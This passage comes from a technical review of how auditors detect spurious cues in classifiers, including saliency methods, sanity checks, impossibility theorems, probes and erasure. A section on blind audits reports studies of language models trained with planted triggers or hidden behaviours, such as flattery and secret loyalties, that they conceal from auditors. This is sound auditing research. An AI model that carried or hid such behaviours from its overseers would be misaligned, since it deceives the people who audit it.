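(cue tokens among the k highest-ranked tokens) / k,

and they averaged this over the test set. The table gives the results for the toxicity classifiers. An LSTM is an older kind of network than BERT and reads a text in sequence.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order |
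|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

(Integrated gradients used a baseline of mask tokens for BERT and of zeros for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 damaged texts per input.)

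Across all three datasets, the gradient norm had a precision of 0.87 to 1.00 for BERT, compared with 0.29 to 0.59 for gradient times input. For the LSTM, gradient times input found the single tokens every time, but in long film reviews its precision was only 0.35 on the token in context. A developer who tested the method only on single tokens would have overestimated its reliability.

Minor settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking their norm lowered precision to 0.46 or less, probably because positive and negative entries cancel out. On single tokens in long reviews, integrated gradients for BERT scored 0.99 with mask tokens as the baseline and 0.28 with padding tokens. Raising the number of LIME's damaged texts from 100 to 1,000 improved its precision on BERT's single-token toxicity cue from 0.67 to 0.98.

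These models are now old, and each figure comes from one training run, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The dependence on architecture, cue and settings is the more useful result, because it means a developer can't apply a recommendation from one classifier to another. Developers can rerun the protocol on any classifier they can retrain.

The planted cues were also unusually easy to detect, because they always matched the correct label and appeared in about one training example in six. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) criticises earlier tests for using such cues and uses rarer ones in a sentiment classifier built from GPT-2. It paired one actor's name with favourable reviews and another's with unfavourable ones, in only 0.3% of the training set. Inserting the name with the wrong association still lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. When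 the names were rarer still (0.1%) and matched the label only 80% of the time, accuracy fell by 4 points.

When the cue is that weak, the classifier also uses the rest of the review, so even a perfect method might not rank the name first. Eshuijs and colleagues propose a different score, which traces what individual attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens) contribute to the label, and they report that it detects the planted names effectively.

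Planted tokens are also easy for a person to recognise, whereas a word like "please" may not look suspicious to an auditor who isn't already thinking about politeness. Later experiments tested this problem directly. Some cues, such as the length of a text, the number of words two sentences share, or a condescending tone, have no specific location, so they may affect the output even when no single word should get a high score.

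### Classifiers built from large language models

Lee and colleagues planted a cue in Llama-3.2-1B, a small chat model, by fine-tuning it to answer with a specific Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". The test works the same way as it would on a classifier, though this model is not one. They measured roughly what share of the positive saliency each method gave to the trigger word.

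| Method | Strongly trained version | Mildly trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Shapley value sampling (a form of SHAP) | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| KernelSHAP (another form) | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | −0.01 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but the scores in the second are all close to zero. The strongly trained version had lost most of its other abilities and solved only 8% of a set of school mathematics problems. The mildly trained version solved 51%, about as many as the original model, so it is the more realistic of the two, but no method was much use on it.

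Results for norm classifiers are more encouraging. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 16 variants of saliency methods on hate speech classifiers, which were either fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models or Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models prompted with a definition of hate speech. For each comment that mentioned a race, gender or religion, they recorded the largest absolute score that a method gave to an identity word. They also swapped the identity for another and measured how much the predicted probability changed. A useful method gives identity words high scores in the comments where the swap changes the probability a lot.

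Occlusion did best for BERT, and norms of gradient-based scores did best for Qwen3-4B. Averages over the embedding were again much worse than norms. On 4,000 comments about race, Qwen3-4B's probability moved by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with higher gradient norms and 0.09 points in the other half. Asking GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, whether each prediction relied on bias worked less well. The 399 predictions it flagged moved by an average of 4.42 points, and the rest by 2.35.

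The split by gradient norm had a correlation of only 0.19 with the size of the change, so a minority of comments probably account for most of the 5.02 points. Some of the difference may come from the classifier's confidence. If its output is close to 0 or 1, gradients of the probability are small for every word, and a swap will usually have little effect.

The researchers also ranked different versions of a classifier by how much saliency they gave to identity words, hoping to pick the fairest. This was less reliable than swapping the identities in a few hundred validation comments and measuring the change. For the prompted models, swapping ranked the versions perfectly. So an auditor who already has a list of suspect words should test them with minimal pairs.

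Saliency scores can also be used in training. Wang and colleagues penalized high scores on identity words, which reduced several kinds of unfairness with little or no loss of accuracy. But some saliency methods then became worse at detecting the remaining bias, especially attention-based scores in models trained with an attention-based penalty. Occlusion and most of the norm-based scores were less affected. Developers who penalize one saliency score in training should therefore audit the model with another.

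Many comparisons use a less suitable answer key, the words that human annotators marked as important. *LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces LIME's masked words with fluent rewrites from a language model, which is sensible because a classifier may behave oddly on broken text. On film reviews it reached an AUC of 0.681, compared with 0.665 for integrated gradients and about 0.51 for ordinary LIME. It also improved on LIME by 87% on HateXplain, the collection of social media posts. But agreement with annotators is a poor test of whether a method finds spurious cues, because people wouldn't mark those cues as important. If a classifier relied on one, a method that correctly ranked it first would score lower.

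*DMDIntel* (2026) uses a better test, masking the highest-scoring words and measuring how far accuracy falls. On HateXplain, masking the words chosen by integrated gradients caused large drops. According to the paper, which proposes a rival method, integrated gradients often concentrate on a few toxic keywords and miss words whose importance depends on context.

### Following up scores with edited text

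Saliency scores are most useful for choosing which tests to run. Wessel and Horych (2024), in *Beyond the Surface*, combined saliency scores with tests for a RoBERTa classifier that labels news sentences as biased or unbiased. This classifier resembles a norm classifier because it learned from experts' judgements of whether the wording was slanted.

Wessel and Horych ran LIME on the sentences labelled as biased, kept the five highest scores from each and averaged the scores for each word. Rare, emotive words such as "Bizarrely", "Lefty" and "heartlessness" had the highest averages. They take this as a hint, though not proof, that the classifier pays too much attention to such words. The hint is weaker than it looks because the top words occurred only once each, so their averages are single scores, each based on just 100 damaged texts. Averaging reduces the noise in the scores of common words,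 so rare words would tend to reach the top by luck.

The follow-up tests are more informative. In one, the researchers put statements in quotation marks and attributed them to someone else, as in "Critics argue that ...". Reporting a slanted opinion doesn't make the report slanted, so the correct label was "unbiased". The classifier flagged 82% of the slanted statements as biased when they stood alone and 52% when they were quoted. Hate speech filters make the same kind of mistake when they flag counter-speech.

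Wessel and Horych conclude that the classifier can't tell when a statement is a quotation. The drop from 82% to 52% suggests that it does respond to the quotation, but not enough. There were only 50 slanted statements, and Wessel and Horych concede that a sentence with a quotation can sometimes be biased.

The follow-up tests for names and groups found smaller effects. Removing named entities from the test sentences lowered the F1 score from 0.82 to 0.79. In template sentences where only the group changed, F1 was 0.75 for words about women and 0.68 for words about men. The follow-up therefore gives much stronger evidence that the classifier relies on charged wording than that it relies on names.

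### Sanity checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a saliency method depends on the classifier at all. They worked with images, where a saliency map highlights pixels instead of words.

One test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so the saliency map should change. The other test trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them. This network has learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

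Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. An auditor looking at such a map might think the network had recognised a bird when the method had only traced the bird's outline.

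With random weights, the signs of the scores from gradient times input and integrated gradients became unrelated to the original ones, but the outline of the bird remained visible. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input, so a black pixel with value zero gets no score whatever the weights are. Politeness gets a zero in the blunt example for the same reason.

A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that, on images, every method that leaves the gradient computation unmodified gives different scores when the model's weights are randomized. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because gradient times input passes it and still missed more than half of the planted toxicity tokens in BERT.

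### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some methods can fail even when implemented perfectly. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if one classifier is a weighted sum of two others, its saliency scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Using the scores from such methods to predict how the output would respond to a change in a feature, or to identify spurious features, can be no better than random guessing.

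For example, suppose the input has a single feature with a baseline value of 0 and an actual value of 1, and the output rises from 0 to 1 between them. By completeness, the feature's score is 1. One classifier's output might finish rising before 0.5 and stay flat from there, while another's stays flat until 0.9 and then rises steeply. A small change to the actual input affects only the second classifier's output, but the feature has the same score in both.

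The proof needs a class of models rich enough to contain such pairs. Neural networks easily qualify, but linear models don't. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, which is why the scores for the invented classifier were correct. The theorem also doesn't cover incomplete methods, such as the gradient norm, which did best on BERT. It is a worst-case result, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how often trained classifiers cause this failure.

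Replacing a word is a bigger change than a small step near the input. Completeness ensures that the attributions add up to the effect of returning every feature to its baseline, but when features interact, a single attribution may not equal the effect of removing that feature alone. Suppose that politeness mattered only for harmful acts, so that the invented score became 0.5 − h + 2hp. For a polite harmful act, integrated gradients with a zero baseline assign 1 to politeness and 0 to harm. Removing the politeness would lower the score by 2, and removing the harm would lower it by 1.

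*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly with changed inputs, which can outperform more complex methods. For a suspected cue, these inputs would be minimal pairs, which differ only in that cue. Xie and Al-Moubayed's results also favor direct tests. In the nonlinear version of their classifier, three saliency methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But their rankings correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effect of changing each latent, and none reliably predicted the effect's direction. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

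Another theorem concerns retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can reflect the individual model, stay the same across retrainings and put every pair of features in order. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. For two interchangeable features, the order reverses in up to half of retrainings. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, working mainly with decision-tree models. (Their paper describes the earlier theorem as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is a mistake, since integrated gradients have both.)

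Spurious cues are by definition correlated with legitimate ones. If harm and politeness always coincide in training, two copies of a classifier trained separately may differ, with one relying mostly on harm and the other mostly on politeness. Their saliency rankings may then differ and both be correct, so an audit of one copy doesn't carry over to the other. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models, which makes the ranking stable by reporting interchangeable features as tied. The average is useful for describing a training procedure, but an auditor who relied on it could miss that the copy about to be deployed depends almost entirely on politeness.

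## Whether explanations reveal a cue the auditor does not suspect

The researchers who planted tokens in film reviews knew which tokens to look for. An auditor usually doesn't know which cue to look for and might never inspect a text that contains it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this problem with image classifiers in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Their example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a tag the hospital added. They didn't study norm classifiers, but an auditor of one can be in the same position.

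### Planting a cue in X-rays

The classifiers sorted hand X-rays by age group, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues planted a cue (a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, the cue marked the pre-puberty class.

To check whether a classifier relied on the cue, they took images that lacked it and that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They then added the cue to each image and computed

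reliance score = (images that move to the planted class) / (all images tested).

They called a classifier reliant if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They tested four saliency methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. To compare two saliency maps, they used an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They defined three measures:

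- Known cue: how closely a reliant classifier's map matches an ideal map that highlights only the cue, when the image contains the cue. A high score is good.
- Cause for concern: how similar the maps of a reliant and a normal classifier are when the image lacks the cue. A high score means that an auditor would probably notice nothing wrong.
- False alarm: how closely a normal classifier's map resembles a reliant one's when the image contains the cue. A variant compares the normal classifier's map with the ideal map instead. A high score is bad on both.

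The table shows the results for hand X-rays.

| Method | Tag present, reliant: match to ideal | Tag present, normal: match to ideal | Tag absent: reliant vs normal | Blur present, reliant: match to ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

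The maps highlight a tag that the classifier relies on, as the first column shows, but they highlight it only somewhat less when the classifier ignores it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for normal classifiers (0.76) than for reliant ones (0.71). An auditor therefore can't conclude from a highlighted tag that the classifier relies on it. The blur was hard to find even in images that contained it, perhaps because it has no distinct shape for a map to outline.

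### Images that lack the cue

The third column is harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the maps of reliant and normal classifiers clearly differed. By the definition of the measure, this difference should give the auditor some chance of noticing a problem, but Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone.

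They argue that the methods are more likely to raise a false alarm than a justified one, because the false-alarm scores (0.51 to 0.55 for the same three methods) are higher than the concern scores. This doesn't follow, because a low concern score counts in a method's favour.

A better reason is that, in their account, an auditor inspects one classifier's maps one image at a time, without a normal copy for comparison. Even with such a copy, the auditor would see only that the maps differ. A map also can't highlight a tag in an image that has none.

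The difference may not come from the cue. Two normal classifiers trained separately might also produce maps with a similarity of only 0.37, and the study gives no such baseline. The results for blur support this doubt, because the same three methods had even lower concern scores (0.24 to 0.29) although their maps barely picked out the blur when it was present. Low similarity between maps is therefore poor evidence that an auditor could identify the cue.

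### Concepts and training examples

The study also tested two kinds of explanation that don't score the parts of an input. The first, concept activation, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the auditor chooses. The auditor collects examples of the concept, such as X-rays with tags, and trains a linear classifier to separate their internal activations from those of other images. The weights of this linear classifier give a direction v in the space of activations. If h is the activations for one image and fₖ(h) is the score for class k, then

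sensitivity = ∇fₖ(h) · v.

A positive value means that a small step towards "tag" raises the score for class k.

For norm classifiers, this has an advantage over gradient times input, because the image or text doesn't have to contain the concept. In the invented politeness classifier, the sensitivity to politeness is 2 for every description, including blunt ones. But the auditor first has to think of testing for politeness.

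When the researchers tested for each cue in the hand X-rays, concept activation detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but was less able to detect reliance on the blur. When they tested only concepts that a radiologist would consider, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test found no significant difference between classifiers that relied on a spurious cue and normal ones. Concept activation gave few false alarms, so a positive result deserves more trust than a highlighted tag does.

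Software can propose concepts by cutting images into segments, so the auditor would not have to guess them. Adebayo and colleagues found that this method isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The other kind of explanation ranks the training examples by their influence on one prediction. It estimates how the loss on a test input x would change if training gave slightly more weight to a training example z:

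influence = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L is the loss, the gradients are with respect to the classifier's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the most influential examples for a tagged X-ray all have tags, the auditor may notice the pattern. But this works only if the auditor chooses a tagged X-ray to begin with.

This ranking can also be falsely reassuring. One would expect the most influential examples for a pre-puberty hand to be other pre-puberty hands, and researchers sometimes use the share of influential examples from the same class as a measure of quality. That share was higher for classifiers that relied on the tag, because the tag linked the images in that class. The rankings are also approximate, because the researchers computed them on a simpler model that imitated the network.

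### What people concluded from explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend each of several dog-breed classifiers for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, influential training examples or no explanation. Half of them heard about possible spurious cues beforehand. The table gives the median ratings.

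| Explanation | Reliant, no hint | Reliant, hint | Normal, no hint | Normal, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a hint, no explanation led participants to reject the reliant classifiers conclusively. With a hint, only concept activation did.

Even without a hint, though, the explanations seem to have raised some doubt. People who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores gave reliant classifiers a median rating of 3, one point below normal ones, while people who saw no explanation rated both at 4. But a median of 3 wouldn't stop a deployment. Nearly half of the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, so specialists might do better.

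More information can also make people less suspicious. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that supposedly predicted who would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% it would have had if it had predicted that everyone would pass.

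Each participant saw eight candidates and the model's decisions. Some also saw accurate but irrelevant material, such as the model's overall accuracy, charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. Participants who saw all of this material agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. In the group with the least material, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem involving race or gender, and fewer did so in the other two groups. Three people in the whole study partly identified the rule, and nobody stated it fully.

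Correll and colleagues show that an accurate explanation can increase trust in a discriminatory model without giving any information about how the model decides. They deliberately left out feature-importance scores, so their study doesn't show that saliency scores mislead people.

### Differences that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown cues than these results suggest. They trained a second classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a reliant or a normal model, instead of measuring the similarity between two maps. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

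The cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the second classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 60. The table shows the second classifier's accuracy on images that lacked the cue, where people have no cue to see. Each range in the table covers the three cues.

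| Explanation | dSprites, planted class | dSprites, other classes | 3dshapes, planted class | 3dshapes, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.84–0.90 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Influential training examples | 0.88–0.94 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.62–0.84 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.62–0.65 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.53–0.65 | 0.56–0.64 |

(dSprites and 3dshapes are two collections of artificial images. Extracted concepts are a model's internal information about features such as shape, which is a different method from concept activation.)

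On 3dshapes, the second classifier could tell almost perfectly from a saliency map whether a model relied on the cue, even when the image had no cue and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of reliance when they looked at those maps. The concern measure used by Adebayo and colleagues was 0.81 to 0.85 on the same dataset, which would suggest that the maps reveal little. So maps that look alike can still differ in a consistent way that a trained classifier can detect.

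This is good evidence that the explanations contain the information, but an auditor can't easily use it. The method requires access to the training data and procedure, enough computing power to train 200 models, and examples of models that rely on the cue. Somebody must already know the cue to produce those examples, and in that case testing with minimal pairs would take fewer resources.

A detector would be more useful if it could learn from many planted cues and then recognise reliance on a new one. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate detector for each cue, so their scores don't show whether this is possible.

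### Tracing a cue to a stage of training

With a full record of training, a developer can also ask when a classifier picked up a cue. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate how the final model would have behaved if it had skipped one stage of training. For a stage S,

effect of S = g(final model) − g(model trained without S),

where g is a measure of behaviour, such as the log-probability that the model assigns to a particular label. To avoid retraining, they approximate how each update in the stage carried through all the later updates. A positive effect means that the stage raised g.

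They applied this to two classifiers. The first was a norm classifier trained on CivilComments to detect toxicity, where the cue was the mention of an identity group. The second was trained to classify hair colour in CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, where the cue was gender, which is correlated with blonde hair. They divided each training run into ten stages and measured how well the classifier's output predicted the cue instead of the correct label.

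Retraining confirmed the direction of the estimates. In CivilComments, skipping the three stages with the largest positive effects made the toxicity classifier's output predict identity mentions less well, and skipping the two stages with negative effects made it predict them better. In CelebA, skipping the top two stages lowered the log-probability of the cue by 0.113, and skipping the bottom one raised it by 0.086.

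These changes could occur even if reliance on the cue stayed the same. Toxicity and identity mentions are correlated in the data, so a classifier that becomes worse at detecting toxicity may also become worse at predicting identity mentions. Testing with minimal pairs that change only the identity group would show whether reliance on the cue changed.

In a separate test with three stages, the estimates for individual examples correlated with the results of retraining at 0.86 to 0.98 for CivilComments and 0.55 to 0.84 for CelebA. The method is least reliable for early stages, because the possible error grows exponentially with the number of later updates. Using deliberately poisoned images, Zhang and colleagues found that it also works less well when the harmful examples are spread evenly through training. The same would probably apply to a prejudice that annotators share throughout a dataset.

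The developer must also name the cue before measuring its effect, so the method can help locate the data responsible for a known cue but not discover an unknown one.

### Blind audits by AI agents

In a blind audit, researchers plant a cue or behaviour and the auditor has to find it. Most recent blind audits use AI agents as auditors, which makes it practical to repeat the search on many models and compare tools.

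In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 image recognisers with planted cues, such as a bird detector that gave lower scores to birds away from a beach. Their agent generated and edited images to test its guesses about each recogniser's cues. It then predicted which new images would score high or low, and started again if its predictions were wrong. Checking its conclusions this way worked better than stopping at the first one.

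Another ten recognisers had two cues each. When a high score required both cues, the agent found both in four of the five models. When either cue was enough, it found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A simpler agent that didn't check its conclusions never found both. Norm classifiers may well have redundant cues, where either one is enough for a high score.

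In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured what interpretability tools add. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each input listed ten fields, such as a car's colour, brand and horsepower, and the rule used one to four of them. The auditing agent saw ten inputs with their answers, plus the output of one tool, and had to predict the answers to the other inputs. The table gives results for the models that were not trained to explain their decisions.

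| Tool | Accuracy of predictions | F1 for the fields used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4% | 65.7% |
| Gradient saliency | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% |

(Relevance patching is another gradient-based method. The logit lens shows which words a model's intermediate activations point to, and circuit tracing maps connections between its internal features.)

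Only the gradient-based tools clearly helped, and they helped more with identifying the right fields than with recovering the full rule. When the rule used four fields, relevance patching raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7% but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. This is still the best evidence here that saliency can help an auditor who doesn't know the cue. But the task was unusually favourable, because every input contained every field and the agent had a list of all ten. An auditor of a norm classifier has no such list, and many texts won't contain the cue.

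The poor results for the other tools may partly reflect how the researchers trained the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that the original training had damaged the models' ability to chat and reason normally. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method. Results from the logit lens improved most in the models whose general abilities recovered most, though this is only a correlation.

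Wang and colleagues also planted biases in models that answer medical questions, such as choosing a lower dose for Asian patients. An auditing agent saw ten biased answers and could then question the model and use interpretability tools. It was best at finding the racial bias, followed by gender and then age. Three tools helped with race, but one of them, which pushes the model's activations towards honesty, lowered the average score for age by 0.21 on a five-point scale. The agent did better when the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79.

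In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for written evidence. They trained 56 chat models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and not to admit them. An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
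| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor began, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent didn't use, because it rarely called the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Their agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so current agents may use the same evidence better.

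The most successful tools in *AuditBench* work by getting a model to write something revealing, so they would be no use on a norm classifier that returns only a score. The closest equivalent for such a classifier is to generate many varied inputs and look for patterns in the scores, as the searches for reward-model biases do.

Those searches rarely give a success rate on real models. He and colleagues found six possible biases in a real reward model, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Because nobody had planted these biases, the number of others the search missed is unknown.

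## Probes and the erasure of encoded information

Politeness is often spread over a whole text, so saliency scores for single words can miss it. A probe trained on the network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output, may detect it more easily.

### Training a probe

A linear probe takes a list of activations a and computes

P(polite) = 1/(1 + e^(−(w · a + b))).

The auditor labels some texts as polite or blunt, runs the classifier on them, records the activations at one layer and fits the weights w and b. The classifier itself doesn't change.

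*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trains probes in a typical way. A language model responded to toxic prompts from Civil Comments, and the researchers averaged its activations over each response at each of 34 layers. A RoBERTa toxicity classifier scored the responses, and those scoring 0.5 or more were labeled toxic. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression on each layer's activations to predict these labels. Because the labels came from another norm classifier, the probes could have learned that classifier's spurious cues.

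If a probe does much better than guessing the most common label, a linear function can recover the property, or something correlated with it, from the activations. This holds only for texts like those used to train the probe. One of the probes that Wang and colleagues trained to detect malicious requests caught only 7.5% of those in a new dataset.

A probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the classifier relies on the property being probed, as the invented example shows. The classifier with the score 0.5 − h ignores politeness, and we can assume its only activation is h. In the training data every harmless act is polite and every harmful act is blunt, so a probe that predicts "polite" whenever h = 0 is 100% accurate. An auditor who took this as evidence of reliance would reject a classifier that works perfectly. The probe has learned to detect harm, so it would label a polite harmful act "blunt".

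Even a probe that really detects politeness doesn't show that the classifier relies on it. If the activations are h and p and the output layer gives p a weight of zero, a probe can identify politeness correctly for all four kinds of act even though politeness doesn't affect the classifier's output.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. They define

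selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was 97.3% accurate on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

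*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe. Its own probe reached 74.48% on a control task, although other tests suggested that this probe learned little by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can transmit the labels given the activations, which also accounts for how hard the property is to extract.

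*Refit the Probe* (2026) still uses control tasks, and its control probes scored within 0.2 points of the 50% baseline on a task where the real probes were almost perfect. But high selectivity rules out only memorisation. In the invented example, a probe whose only input is h can't memorise a random label for each text, so it would score about 50% on the control task. Its selectivity for politeness would be about 50 points, even though it detects harm.

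A control that holds the correlated property fixed works better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed activations from different positions in a model's written reasoning. Position alone helped to predict the label, so one control shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. An auditor could likewise shuffle the politeness labels among texts with the same verdict. In the invented data this would leave every label the same, because all acceptable texts are polite and all unacceptable ones are blunt. The control probe would also be 100% accurate, and a selectivity of zero would correctly show that these data can't separate politeness from harm.

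### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models encode properties that are useless for their task. They trained inference models on sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the label. They trained comparison models on the same number of ordinary pairs and probed both for tense on new sentences. They repeated the test for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. The table gives the probes' accuracy for one type of model, which reads a sentence in both directions and averages the results.

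| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained where the property never varies | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 50% |
| Number of subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 50% |
| Number of object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 50% |

Probe accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property could have helped the models with their task. Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. When the models started with random embeddings, probe accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training.

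In a separate experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained models to tell whether two artificial strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller models encoded it less. Norm classifiers built on large language models should encode even more irrelevant information, since they start with much more pretrained knowledge than word embeddings provide.

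Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one. If a sufficiently powerful probe can't decode a property from the activations, later layers can't use that property.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) trained toxicity probes on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and traced which internal components affected the probe and which affected the model's output. In the toxicity cases, ablating the components that affected only the probe never changed the output, while ablating those that affected only the output changed it every time, with negligible effect on the probe. The models were generating text rather than judging it, but an auditor could run the same test on a norm classifier.

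### Erasing a property to see whether it matters

Erasure goes a step further than probing. If a classifier relies on politeness, removing politeness from its activations should change its output.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear probe for the property and removes the direction w that the probe uses:

a′ = (I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw)) a.

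Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a unchanged, and the subtracted part is the component of a along w. The probe's weighted sum w · a′ is then zero for every input. Another probe may still read the property from other directions, so INLP trains a new probe on the projected activations and repeats the projection until linear probes do no better than guessing.

Suppose the invented classifier's activations are (h, p) and all four kinds of act are equally common. The politeness probe then learns w = (0, 1), and the projection turns (h, p) into (h, 0). A classifier that computes 0.5 − h gives the same scores as before. One that computes 0.5 − h + 2p loses its last term, so its scores change, which shows that it relied on politeness.

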